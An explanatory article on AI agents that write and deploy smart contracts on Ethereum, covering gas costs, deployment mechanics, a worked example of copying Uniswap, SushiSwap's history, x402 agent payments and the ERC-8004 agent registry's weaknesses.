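# AI agents that write and deploy smart contracts on open blockchains

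## Smart contracts, open blockchains and AI agents

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money and other assets, and it runs as written whenever somebody calls it. A permissionless blockchain is a shared ledger and computer that people can use without approval, so anyone with a little of its currency can add a contract. Until recently, human programmers did this. Now AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, also write and launch contracts. How much this matters depends largely on who can change or stop the contract afterwards, and who can stop the agent.

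Ethereum, which has run since 2015, is the standard case. Many other chains run the same kind of contract code.

### Accounts, keys and transactions

Thousands of computers around the world, known as nodes, keep Ethereum's ledger. Every twelve seconds the protocol randomly picks one participant, called a validator, to bundle waiting transactions into a block. *Blocks*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, explains that the other validators then rerun the transactions and accept the block only if they get the same result. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would invalidate everything after it. Validators also put up 32 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) as collateral, which they can lose if they cheat. No central authority can reverse a payment on request. After a while a block becomes final, and undoing it would then take an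 attack costing many billions of dollars, according to *Transactions*, from the same documentation.

An account on this ledger is an address with a balance. *Ethereum accounts* distinguishes two types. An externally owned account is controlled by whoever has its private key, a secret number that software picks at random and writes as 64 characters. The address is calculated from the key, and nobody can reverse the calculation. A contract account has no private key, and its code alone determines what it does.

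Opening an externally owned account on Ethereum is free and requires no form, name or waiting period. A program generates a random number, and the account is ready to use. Unlike a bank, Ethereum has no step for checking which person or company is behind an account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), lists this ability to create accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI.

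Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* compares the private key to a password, but nobody can reset a private key the way a bank can reset a password. An owner who loses the key loses the account, and a thief who copies it has the same powers as the owner.

The key signs transactions, and every change to the ledger begins with a transaction. A transaction can send ether to another account, call a contract, or deploy a new contract. Contracts cannot start transactions themselves. A contract's code runs only when it is called, and it can then call other contracts, pay out funds or deploy further contracts. A contract meant to pay wages every Friday pays them only if a person or program sends it a transaction that day.

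Each transaction costs a fee based on gas, a measure of how much computation and storage the transaction uses. The sender pays for gas in ether at a price that moves with demand, even if the transaction fails partway. *Gas and fees* gives two reasons for the charge: it makes spam expensive, and it guarantees that a program stuck in an endless loop eventually runs out of money and halts. Permanent storage is expensive, so deploying a contract costs far more than making a payment. Because every transaction costs a fee, a new account, including an AI agent's, can do very little until somebody puts ether in it.

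### What a smart contract is and how it holds assets

A contract consists of code, stored data and a balance, all at one address. Contracts are often compared to vending machines, and *Introduction to smart contracts* gives a short example of one in Solidity, the most common contract language. It starts with a stock of 100 cupcakes. Anyone may call the "purchase" function, and if they send at least one ether per cupcake and there is enough stock, the contract credits the cupcakes to them. A second function, "refill", adds to the stock, but it works only for the "owner", the account that deployed the contract. The code records that account's address at deployment.

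The example contract, written for teaching, happens to have no function for withdrawing ether. Buyers can pay in, but nobody, including the owner, can ever take the money out. On an ordinary web server, the programmer could add the missing lines, but the code at an Ethereum address does not change after deployment, so the ether would stay there for good. Developers can plan ahead for changes by routing calls through a second contract that points to replaceable code.

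A contract can hold ether and other assets, most of which are tokens. A token is itself a contract, with a table of how many units each address has. An exchange contract "holds" 500 units of a token only in the sense that the token contract's table lists the number 500 next to the exchange's address. To move the units, the exchange contract calls the token contract's transfer function. Whoever wrote the token contract decided what else can happen to that entry, such as whether a privileged account can freeze it.

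### Three meanings of "open"

People who call a blockchain open may have any of several properties in mind, and a chain can have one without the others.

Ethereum's node software is open source, so anyone may inspect and run it. *Nodes and clients* lists the licences of several independent programs for running a node: Geth, the most widespread, is under the GNU LGPL, Besu is under Apache 2.0, and Prysm is under the GPL. Open-source software alone does not make a network open to everyone, since Besu also runs permissioned networks, where an operator decides who takes part.

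The code of every deployed contract is also public. The chain stores it as bytecode, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces from the programmer's source code. Nodes need the bytecode to run the contract, so it cannot be secret. Many developers upload the human-readable source to sites such as Etherscan, which people use to look up Ethereum's records, but the protocol does not require this, and for some contracts only the bytecode is available. A skilled reader or a capable model can still recover a good deal from bytecode, but most of the names and comments that explain the programmer's intent are gone. Even when code is public, copyright and licence terms can restrict its reuse.

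The property of open blockchains that matters most for AI agents is that anyone can deploy a contract without having it reviewed first. *Introduction to smart contracts* says a deployer only needs to learn to program in a contract language and have enough ether for the fee. A language model that writes Solidity removes much of the need for whoever runs it to learn the language.

### DeFi, stablecoins and oracles

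Most of the money in contracts is in decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of exchanges, lending and other financial services that run as contracts. An exchange may be a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price between them by a formula. In a lending example from Fortune, a user locks up ether as collateral in a MakerDAO contract, which then lets the user create a certain amount of a token called Dai without involving a loan officer. Because contracts can call one another, a developer can build a new service from existing ones, but a fault in one can then spread to the services that depend on it.

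Dai is a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, puts the value of all stablecoins at more than $300 billion in 2026. Private companies issue the largest ones, and their token contracts usually include functions for blocking an address or freezing its funds. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, treat these functions as one of the few ways to intervene directly on the chain, but note that money launderers still use stablecoins. An agent that keeps its funds in such a token therefore depends on the issuer not to freeze them, unlike an agent that holds only ether.

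Contracts cannot access data outside the chain. Each node runs the contract for itself, so if a contract looked up the price of ether in dollars on a website, the price might change between one node's request and the next. In the example that *Oracles* gives, one node would then compute 3 and another 7, and the nodes could no longer agree on the ledger. An oracle is a service that fetches the figure off the chain and writes it to the chain in a transaction, so that every node reads the same number. This requires trusting the oracle. Allen and colleagues note that even a well-built oracle can guarantee that the data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right.

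### AI agents and their wallets

Language models run off the chain because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, while all nodes must reach the same result. Running a model on the chain would also cost an enormous amount of gas. In practice, an AI agent on a blockchain is a model that runs on an ordinary or rented server and sends transactions to the chain.

The model acts through tool calls. The developer gives it a list of tools, such as tools for reading a balance, compiling code or sending a transaction, with a description of each. To call a tool, the model outputs a short structured text with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads this text, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then selects the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something interrupts it.

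A wallet here is software that manages keys and signs with them. Marino and Juels describe several kits that let a model use one. AgentKit, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gives agents tools to manage wallets and deploy contracts. ElizaOS, an open-source framework, includes a "Token Launcher" agent that deploys and promotes meme tokens. An agent could instead write its own tools using common programming libraries.

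The model can do all of this without seeing the private key, as long as the wallet software signs what the model submits. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, points out that the ability to sign gives the same control as the key itself, whereas the access codes for most web services have a limited scope and an issuer who can revoke them. Agents differ in how much of this ability they get. Some only read the chain, some prepare transactions for a person to sign, some act within powers that a person has delegated to them, and some sign on their own. Algithami adds a category for groups of agents that work together.

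How an agent uses its wallet matters as much as whether it can sign transactions. Automated trading is older than language models. A fixed trading bot follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as buying when a price falls below some level, and anyone who has the rules can list everything it might do. An agent that calls existing contracts has more freedom. It might read the news, choose among a dozen exchanges and change its plan halfway. It can also make mistakes that no programmer anticipated. Marino and Juels describe how an agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. In such cases, though, other people wrote the contracts, which often have a record of use, and the loss falls mainly on the agent's own account.

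An agent that writes and deploys a contract adds a program to the chain with its own address and rules. Strangers can put money into the contract, and it can still be called after the agent's server is off. A bug in it can cost money to people who have never heard of the agent. The boundary with other kinds of activity is somewhat blurred, since an agent can launch a token with hardly any writing by filling in a name and a symbol on somebody else's template. An agent may also change part of an existing contract's code and deploy the result at a new address, or design a contract from nothing.

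### Who is in control

It is not obvious who "the creator" of such a contract is. Suppose a start-up runs an agent that writes the code. An employee clicks "approve", and a wallet service signs the deployment, using ether supplied by an investor. The contract gives special powers, such as pausing withdrawals, to a multisig (short for "multiple signatures"), an arrangement in which any four of a group of seven people can act together. Several thousand users then deposit money. The writer, signer, funder, admin and users are all different parties, and the agent may have no power over the contract, even though writing the code looks most like creating it.

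The agent's account can just as easily be the admin. This happens when the agent signs with its own wallet and the code makes the deploying account the owner, as the cupcake contract does. If the code has no owner, the contract has no admin. Control belongs to whoever can get transactions signed with the keys that the code recognises, whether or not they wrote the code.

The ledger only partly helps to distinguish these cases. *Transactions* describes an externally owned account as one "managed by a human", a fair assumption when users were people with wallet apps, but the protocol checks only that the signature is valid and that the account can pay. A deployment by an agent looks the same as one by a person. Marino and Juels expect this to make some harmful activity by agents hard to recognise as such. It also lets a person pass off their own contract as the work of an autonomous agent.

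## How an agent reads, rewrites and launches a contract

Most of the work before a deployment happens on the agent's server and leaves almost no trace on the chain. Suppose an operator, the person or company running the agent, asks for an exchange that works like Uniswap, one of the largest on Ethereum, but charges a lower trading fee. The agent has to find Uniswap's code, change it, test the result and pay to launch it.

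### What "rewriting" means

The agent cannot change Uniswap itself. Uniswap's second version, released in 2020, fixes the trading fee at 0.30% in code that no key holder can replace. But the agent can deploy a modified copy at a new address. The copy starts with no deposits and no users. The original stays at its old address, where people can keep trading without knowing about the copy.

If a contract is upgradeable and the agent holds its admin key, the agent can take the more drastic step of replacing the contract's logic. It deploys new code and points the old address to it, so everyone who uses that address gets the new rules. "An AI rewrote a financial contract" could describe either case, but only an upgrade applies the new code to money that people have already deposited.

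### Finding and reading the code

The agent usually starts from a contract's address. One of its tools requests the code at that address from a node, which returns the bytecode as a long string of digits and letters. A second tool can fetch the source code from a block explorer such as Etherscan, if the developers uploaded it. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, places such tools in a layer between the model and the chain, together with the wallet and the contract interfaces. An interface, or ABI, lists a contract's functions and the inputs each one expects, which the model needs to call the contract correctly.

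The software fetches the code at whatever address the model gives it, so the model has to work out whether it is the right code. The address of an upgradeable contract may hold only a short program that forwards calls to the real logic. A usable copy of Uniswap's second version needs the factory contract that creates pools, the pools themselves, and the router that most traders' wallets call.

If developers have not published the source code, a disassembler can turn the bytes into named instructions, and a decompiler then tries to group those instructions into functions and conditions. Function names are replaced by four-byte selectors, which the compiler calculates from each function's name and input types. The selector a9059cbb, for example, belongs to the standard function for transferring tokens, and public databases list many others. Variable names are missing too, so the agent has to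 guess from the surrounding instructions whether a stored number is a fee, a deadline or a balance.

An agent can copy a contract exactly without understanding its code. The data that created the original is public, so the agent can send the same bytes again, perhaps with different starting values at the end. It needs to understand the code only to change it.

### Editing and testing on a private copy of the chain

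Free programs such as Foundry and Hardhat can run a private copy of Ethereum on the agent's server, with the contracts and balances the real chain had at a chosen block. The agent gets test accounts with fake ether, and its transactions go through immediately at no cost. It can trade against Uniswap's actual code, check the result, then discard the copy and start again.

To change a Uniswap pool's fee from 0.30% to 0.05%, the agent has to change several numbers in the code. The pool follows the constant-product rule: if it holds *x* ether and *y* tokens, a trade must leave *x* × *y* at least as large as before, not counting the fee. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers, so the pool's code expresses 0.30% as three thousandths. It multiplies each new balance by 1,000, subtracts three times the amount the trader paid in, and checks that the product of the two results is at least the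 old product times 1,000². A fee of 0.05% is half a thousandth, so the agent has to switch to ten-thousandths, replacing 1,000 with 10,000, 3 with 5, and 1,000² with 10,000². The router calculates price quotes with the same fee, so the agent has to change it there too.

In 2021 the programmers of Uranium Finance, a copy of Uniswap on another chain, made this kind of edit and missed the third number. Their pools accepted trades that left only a hundredth of the required product, and an attacker took about $50 million. Testing an ordinary trade would not have revealed the mistake, because it would also pass the weaker check. The programmers needed a test that tried to take out too much. Foundry and Hardhat only run the tests they are given, so the model has to choose the tests, and if it missed the third number, it may well not think to test for it.

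The compiler catches simpler errors, rejecting code with invalid syntax or mismatched types. Its error message goes into the model's next input, so the model can correct the code and try again. The compiler also warns when a contract exceeds the protocol's size limit. In an example from *Downsizing contracts to fight the contract size limit*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, the warning includes possible fixes, such as turning on the optimiser or moving code into a library.

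A private copy of the chain has no other users, which is an important gap in testing. On the real chain, Algithami explains, other people can see transactions that are still waiting for a block, and some make money by inserting their own trades before or after them. A trade that gets the expected price in a test can therefore get a worse one on the real chain.

### Creation code, runtime code and the new address

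To deploy a contract, the agent sends its creation code, a program that runs only once. This code runs the constructor, which sets the contract's starting values, such as the owner in the cupcake contract. It then returns the runtime code, which the nodes store at the new address and run on every later call. *EIP-3860* (Swende, Bylica and colleagues, 2021) explains that the creation code usually contains the runtime code and copies it out. An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a numbered document that specifies a change to the protocol.

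When an agent requests a contract's code, the node returns only the runtime code. The agent can learn from this code that only the owner may restock the cupcakes, but not who the owner is. To identify the owner, it has to look at the contract's stored data or find the original creation transaction.

The protocol calculates the address of the new contract with Keccak-256, a hash function that turns any data into a 32-byte fingerprint. It keeps the last 20 bytes. A contract can deploy another contract with an instruction named CREATE, which uses the same formula as an ordinary creation transaction:

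address = last 20 bytes of keccak256(rlp([sender, nonce]))

The sender is the account or contract that deploys. The nonce counts the transactions an ordinary account has sent, or the contracts a contract has created. RLP is Ethereum's standard way of packing values into bytes. The formula does not include the code. If the agent's account makes one unplanned payment before the deployment, the nonce goes up and the contract ends up at a different address.

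A later instruction, CREATE2, uses the code instead of the counter:

address = last 20 bytes of keccak256(0xff ++ sender ++ salt ++ keccak256(creation code))

"++" means joining end to end, 0xff is a fixed byte that distinguishes the two formulas, and the salt is any 32-byte number the deployer picks. Only contracts can use CREATE2, so an agent's account must call a factory contract, which counts as the sender. The agent can announce an address before deploying a contract there. But if anyone can use the factory, someone else with the same creation code and salt can deploy to that address first, so the address does not identify the author.

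Uniswap's factory creates its pools with CREATE2. The router calculates each pool's address using a hash of the pool's creation code, which is hard-coded in the router. When the agent edits the fee, the creation code changes, and so does its hash. If the agent doesn't also update the hash in the router, the router calculates addresses where no pool exists. Unlike Uranium's error, this one makes the first test trade fail.

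### Estimating gas, sending and publishing

Before sending the transaction, the agent requests a gas estimate from a node. The node runs the creation code without recording the result and returns the amount of gas used. The agent then sets a gas limit slightly above this figure and a maximum price per unit of gas.

A model that skips the request and relies on gas charges it learned in training may use outdated values, because upgrades change the charges. In *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), several Ethereum Foundation teams warn that stored gas values will be too low after the next upgrade, causing transactions to fail. The teams replayed past transactions under the new charges and found that most contracts would work as before. A small number would break, typically because their code assumes that some operation needs a fixed amount of gas. Copies of those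 contracts would have the same problem.

The creation transaction has an empty recipient field and contains the creation code as data. The wallet software signs it, and a node passes it to the network. If the transaction succeeds, the receipt shows the new contract's address. If the gas runs out before creation finishes, no contract is created, but the agent's account still pays for the gas used.

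The agent can then publish the source code by uploading it and the compiler settings to a service such as Etherscan or Sourcify. The service compiles the source again and compares the result with the bytecode on the chain. A match proves that the source belongs to the contract, but not that the contract is safe. The protocol does not require this step, but people have good reason to be wary of putting money into a contract they cannot read.

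Several kits package these steps. Coinbase's AgentKit has offered a tool that takes Solidity source and the constructor's inputs, compiles the contract, then signs and sends the transaction. A simpler tool launches a standard token from a name, a symbol and a total supply, so the model has hardly any code to write. ElizaOS does more to check transactions. Romandini and colleagues describe components that score a proposed operation's risk from market conditions and the token's past performance, and block it if the score falls below a threshold that the operator can set. This may stop an agent from buying a collapsing token, but it would not have found Uranium's missing zero. Some wallets also enforce spending limits. With any of these kits, the model still decides which contract to copy, what to change and when the result is good enough to launch.

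### The protocol's limits on size and gas

The runtime code of one contract can be at most 24,576 bytes long. *EIP-170* (Buterin, 2016) explains that the gas for calling a contract does not depend on the length of its code, yet a node has to read all of that code from disk and prepare it. Without a limit, an attacker could make every node do a lot of work for a small fee.

Creation code has a limit of 49,152 bytes, twice the limit for runtime code, which leaves room for a runtime program of the maximum size and a constructor just as long. Before a node runs creation code, it must scan all of it for the places the program may jump to. Swende and colleagues introduced the limit and a small charge for this scan of 2 gas per 32 bytes.

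Ethereum also limits gas. A single transaction could once fill a whole block, but *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas per transaction. The cap took effect with the Fusaka upgrade on 3 December 2025, according to Nixo and Havel's *Fusaka* page on Ethereum's website. Validators set the limit for a whole block. They had raised it from 45 to 60 million gas a few days before the upgrade, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025), and the Fusaka software made 60 million the default.

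For a single contract, the size limit matters more than the gas cap. Storing 24,576 bytes of code uses about 4.9 million gas, which leaves most of the transaction's gas allowance for the constructor. An agent writing a larger program has to split it into several contracts that call each other, as Uniswap's designers did. The protocol lets an account deploy as many contracts as it can pay for.

The upgrades so far in 2026 have not changed these numbers, but the next one, Glamsterdam, would change nearly all of them. It already runs on Sepolia, a public test network. Developers have scheduled it for Hoodi, a second test network, on 15 December 2026, but have not yet set a date for Ethereum itself, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). *EIP-7954* (Rebuffo and Adams, 2025) proposes the larger contract size and is on the official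 list of scheduled changes at Ethereum Improvement Proposals. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) proposes the new charges.

| Rule | In force in late November 2026 | Planned for Glamsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime code per contract | 24,576 bytes | 65,536 bytes |
| Creation code | 49,152 bytes | 131,072 bytes |
| Charge per byte of stored code | 200 gas | 1,530 gas |
| Charge for creating the contract's account | 32,000 gas | 183,600 gas, plus a charge for processing |
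| Gas per transaction | 16,777,216 | the same, but not counting gas for new storage |
| Gas per block | 60 million by default | validators' choice; new charges assume 150 million |

The higher charges are a response to how fast Ethereum's stored data is growing. Silva and colleagues report that new data per day rose from about 105 to 326 mebibytes after the block limit went from 30 to 60 million gas. They also point out that code is cheaper to add than other data, with a new byte costing about 200 gas in a contract's code and about 313 gas in its storage.

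Nobody will be able to deploy a contract of the new maximum size until validators raise the block gas limit well above 60 million. At 1,530 gas per byte, storing 65,536 bytes takes just over 100 million gas. Glamsterdam would exempt this storage gas from the cap on a single transaction, but the transaction would still have to fit into a block.

### What a 10,000-byte contract costs

Under the present rules, the main charges for deploying a contract with 10,000 bytes of runtime code are 21,000 gas for any transaction, 32,000 for creating a contract, and 200 for each byte of stored code:

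21,000 + 32,000 + 200 × 10,000 = 2,053,000 gas

The sender also pays for the data in the transaction, at 4 gas for each zero byte and 16 for each nonzero byte. If the creation code is 10,500 bytes long, this adds at most 168,000 gas, and the scan adds 658. The total is then about 2.2 million gas, plus whatever the constructor uses. An exact copy costs as much to deploy as an original, even though, as Silva and colleagues mention, Ethereum's software stores identical code only once.

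Gas prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether, and change from block to block. Each gwei in the gas price adds 0.002053 ETH to the cost of the deployment's 2,053,000 gas. If ether were worth $3,000, the deployment would cost about $6 at 1 gwei and about $123 at 20 gwei. Prices above 100 gwei were common in 2021, and at those prices the same deployment would cost more than $600.

Under Glamsterdam's charges, creating the account and storing the code would use 15,483,600 gas, about seven and a half times today's 2,053,000. The cost in ether might rise by less, because larger blocks could lower the gas price. Agents can also deploy on second-layer networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Algithami notes that these networks are often where frequent, cost-sensitive activity is practical, although moving assets between networks adds risks.

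### Why the model stays off the chain

The finished contract can run without the agent's server, but the model is too large to fit inside it. A small language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, would fill about 285,000 contracts of the maximum size. At 200 gas per byte, storing it would use 1.4 trillion gas, which is all of Ethereum's capacity for more than three days.

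Running the model would be even less practical. To produce one token (a word or part of one), the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Ethereum charges 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so one token would need about 56 billion gas. That is more than 3,000 times the cap on a transaction and equals about three hours of full blocks. Packing the numbers cleverly could lower the figure, but reading the parameters from storage would raise it again.

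Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but this is a smaller obstacle. Developers can have a model always choose the likeliest next token and do its arithmetic in whole numbers. Every node would then get the same result, but the cost would remain.

A contract can, however, check evidence about a model that ran elsewhere. *AI agents*, a page on Ethereum's website, describes two methods. In one, the agent supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, and the contract can verify the proof without running the model. In the other, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which code it ran. Either method can show where an answer came from, but not whether the answer is good.

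The copied exchange therefore contains only as much of the model's judgement as the agent wrote into its rules. For the fee to follow market conditions, the contract would need a function for changing it, and the agent would have to send a transaction for every change. If the agent's server stops, the fee stays the same and trading continues.

### What the cheaper exchange offers traders

An exchange pool needs deposits before anyone can trade. Suppose the agent deposits 10 ETH and 20,000 units of some token, which sets a starting price of 2,000 tokens per ether. This ratio has to match the market price. If the token traded at 2,500 per ether elsewhere, a trading bot would buy the pool's underpriced ether and leave the agent's deposit worth about 0.11 ETH less.

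When a trader pays *a* ether into a pool with *x* ether and *y* tokens, and the fee is *f*, the constant-product rule gives:

tokens out = *y* × (1 − *f*) × *a* ÷ (*x* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

With Uniswap's fee of 0.30%, 1 ETH buys 20,000 × 0.997 ÷ 10.997, or about 1,813 tokens. With the agent's fee of 0.05%, it buys 20,000 × 0.9995 ÷ 10.9995, or about 1,817. Cutting the fee to a sixth gains the trader about four tokens. The trader still gets over 180 fewer tokens than at the starting price, because adding 1 ETH to a pool that holds only 10 moves the price a long way.

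Now suppose the original pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 tokens. Even with the higher fee, 1 ETH buys about 1,992 tokens there, 175 more than in the copy. The copy has the better price only for trades below roughly 0.025 ETH. To match the original on a 1 ETH trade, it would need about 285 ETH and a proportional number of tokens. Because of its lower fee, the copy needs less than a third of the original's deposits, but that is still more than 28 times what the agent put in.

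The code is a tiny part of the expense. Three contracts of 10,000 bytes cost about 0.006 ETH to deploy at a gas price of 1 gwei, while the agent's small pool already holds assets worth 20 ETH. The copy's lower fee also makes it harder to attract more deposits. Until late December 2025, depositors in Uniswap's second version on Ethereum received the whole 0.30% fee. Holders of Uniswap's token then voted to direct 0.05 percentage points of it to the protocol, which leaves depositors 0.25%. On a trade of 1 ETH, depositors now earn 0.0025 ETH in the original and 0.0005 ETH in the copy, even if they get the copy's whole fee. The copy would therefore need five times as much trading per ether of deposits to pay them the same.

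### SushiSwap's copy of Uniswap

In August 2020 a developer known as Chef Nomi launched SushiSwap, an exchange whose code was largely copied from Uniswap, as Uniswap's licence allowed. Attracting deposits was harder, and SushiSwap paid depositors in its own new token, SUSHI.

People who deposit in a Uniswap pool get receipt tokens, which they can later use to withdraw their share. SushiSwap invited them to place these tokens in its contract and rewarded them with SUSHI, about 1,000 units per block for the first two weeks. Uniswap then charged traders a 0.30% fee and gave all of it to depositors. SushiSwap charged the same fee but gave 0.25% to depositors and 0.05% to SUSHI holders. Uniswap's deposits at first grew several times over as people added money to earn the rewards.

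SushiSwap then used the receipts to withdraw the deposits and move them to its own pools. Depositors depended throughout on whoever could start this migration, which moved roughly $800 million on 9 September. It had almost failed a few days earlier, when Chef Nomi sold SUSHI from the development fund for about $14 million in ether and the token's price collapsed. Control passed to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the exchange FTX, and Chef Nomi later returned the money.

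Uniswap responded a week later with its own token, UNI. It gave 400 UNI to every account that had used the exchange before September and offered more UNI to depositors in four of its pools. Within weeks, Uniswap's deposits reached about $2 billion, more than before SushiSwap's migration.

SushiSwap shows that a copy can win deposits if it pays enough for them. An agent could do the same, since a reward token is just another contract and costs only a few dollars to deploy when gas is cheap. But depositors will accept the token as payment only if they expect somebody to buy it from them, and Uniswap, with its large user base and familiar name, was in a better position to persuade them that somebody would.

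## Three views of what open blockchains give an AI agent

To launch its copy of Uniswap, an agent needs a server, a model and some ether, but not a bank account, a registered company or anyone's permission. Some people think this freedom is the best reason to put agents on blockchains. Others expect it to produce harmful programs that nobody can switch off. A third group thinks both views exaggerate what a wallet does for an agent, since people still run the machines the agent depends on. The groups overlap. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, co-wrote a detailed statement of the second view and co-edited the survey that makes the case for the third.

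### Open access as a benefit

Placeholder's essay *AI Belongs Onchain* (2023) makes an early case for open access. Placeholder is a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain networks. The essay argues that agents will soon outnumber people online and will need to trade with one another for data, computing time and the help of more specialised agents. Banks and card companies are a poor fit for this because they tie every account to a legal identity in some country, and an agent has none. A smart contract doesn't require a legal identity, so an agent can read its functions, pay in tokens and use the service.

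An agent with something to sell can also deploy a contract and take its first customer within minutes, without approval from an app store or payment processor. Other agents can then build on the contract.

Placeholder's second argument is for rules that code enforces. People keep many agreements because they fear a lawsuit or a bad reputation, but nobody can threaten a program with prison. Allen and colleagues, who are sceptical about much else in this field, similarly argue that human business relies on unwritten rules. A lawyer knows without special training that inventing a citation can ruin a good argument, whereas developers have to train a model not to do it. Blockchain protocols suit AI agents because their designers assume that everyone will take the rules literally and look for gaps, and so try to make misconduct impossible or too expensive. On SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI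 services, the buyer pays into a contract that releases the money to the seller only on delivery, so the two can trade without knowing who the other is.

The third attraction is the public record. An agent may reason off the chain, but everything it does on the chain leaves a signed entry that anyone can read. Only the bank and a few authorities could see the same history for a bank account. Placeholder expects people and other agents to check these entries before doing business with an agent, to reward agents that perform well and to take collateral from those that cheat.

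The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, takes a similar view. The Defiant's *Ethereum Joins the Race to Become the AI Economy's Base Layer* reported that in September 2025 the foundation set up an AI team under the researcher Davide Crapis to make Ethereum the "preferred settlement and coordination layer" for agents. In *The Ethereum Foundation's Commitment to DeFi*, St. Louis (2026) calls financial autonomy "a right, not a privilege". He wants DeFi to be permissionless, private, open source and resistant to censorship, with users holding their own keys. He is writing about finance in general, but agents can also use a contract that requires no permission.

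The Foundation's commitment to privacy partly conflicts with Placeholder's public record. On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation introduced zkAPI, a system for buying online services anonymously. A customer deposits credit in a contract once, then authorises each purchase with a mathematical proof that does not reveal who is buying. The provider sees the requests and the payment system records the spending, but neither can link the two. This protects customers from profiling by providers, but it also gives an auditor much less information when the customer is an agent.

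### Paying inside a web request

Agents also need to buy from ordinary websites. In May 2025 Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched x402, a protocol for such purchases, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026). It is named after a web status code. Servers send 404 when they cannot find a page, and the web's designers reserved 402 for "Payment Required". Websites hardly used it. Allen and colleagues attribute this to human impatience, because people dislike deciding whether each article is worth a few cents. An agent can decide almost instantly, within limits its user sets in advance.

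*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) uses the example of an agent that wants data from a weather service. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent requests the data from the weather service's server.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a price, such as 0.01 USDC on Base. USDC is a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and Base is Coinbase's second-layer network.
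3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a third party that checks the signature, submits the transfer to the chain and covers the gas.
5. The server sends the data.

The agent needs no account with the weather service and no ether for gas. The payment becomes final on Base in about two seconds. Card fees make such small payments uneconomical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the payment company Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which comes to about 30 cents on a one-cent purchase.

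x402 does not do away with intermediaries, however. Many sellers rely on the same few facilitators, and a flaw in one affects all its customers. The researchers behind *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) tested 15 major facilitators, which together serve more than 60,000 sellers and 360,000 buyers. They drew up eight security rules, found violations and derived four kinds of attack from them. Attackers could get goods without paying, steal assets, block the service or make the facilitator waste gas. Sellers can make mistakes too. In one attack from *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, a buyer uses a single signed payment several times, because the server releases the data before recording that somebody has already used the payment. In another, the buyer pays and gets nothing.

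Even when everything works, the payment shows only that one account paid another a certain amount, not whether the weather service made up its forecast or why the agent wanted it.

### A public register of agents

An agent choosing between two weather services it has never used needs some evidence about them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed collecting that evidence on the chain. Crapis heads the Foundation's AI team. An ERC is a proposed standard for Ethereum applications, and this one defines three registries, each of which is a contract.

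The identity registry gives every agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services. In the reputation registry, customers leave scores with labels such as "uptime". The validation registry is for independent checks. A validator might repeat the agent's work, with its own money at stake if it reports falsely, or verify a certificate from a trusted execution environment showing which code ran.

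*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the two systems as complementary, with x402 helping an agent pay and registries like these helping the other side decide whether to trust it. But an entry in the identity registry is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities are "functional and non-malicious", only that the file belongs to the registered agent. The owner can also transfer the token, so a buyer can acquire an agent with excellent ratings and run different software behind it. In a forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a developer objected to the title "Trustless Agents", arguing that the standard really creates a registry of service addresses.

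The first months of use give the critics some support. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May, and counted 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. They found no working validation registry on any of the three, although validation is supposed to supply the strongest evidence.

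The ratings were worse. An owner cannot rate their own agent from the account that owns it, but can do so from a second account. The registry doesn't check whether a reviewer has ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulation at about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as belonging to groups of coordinated accounts. Without those accounts' ratings, most of the rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base would have no valid ratings left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum.

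A single reviewer can also move an average as far as they like, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating *v* brings the average to (*n* × *m* + *v*) ÷ (*n* + 1). To reach a chosen average *t*, the attacker therefore submits:

*v* = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

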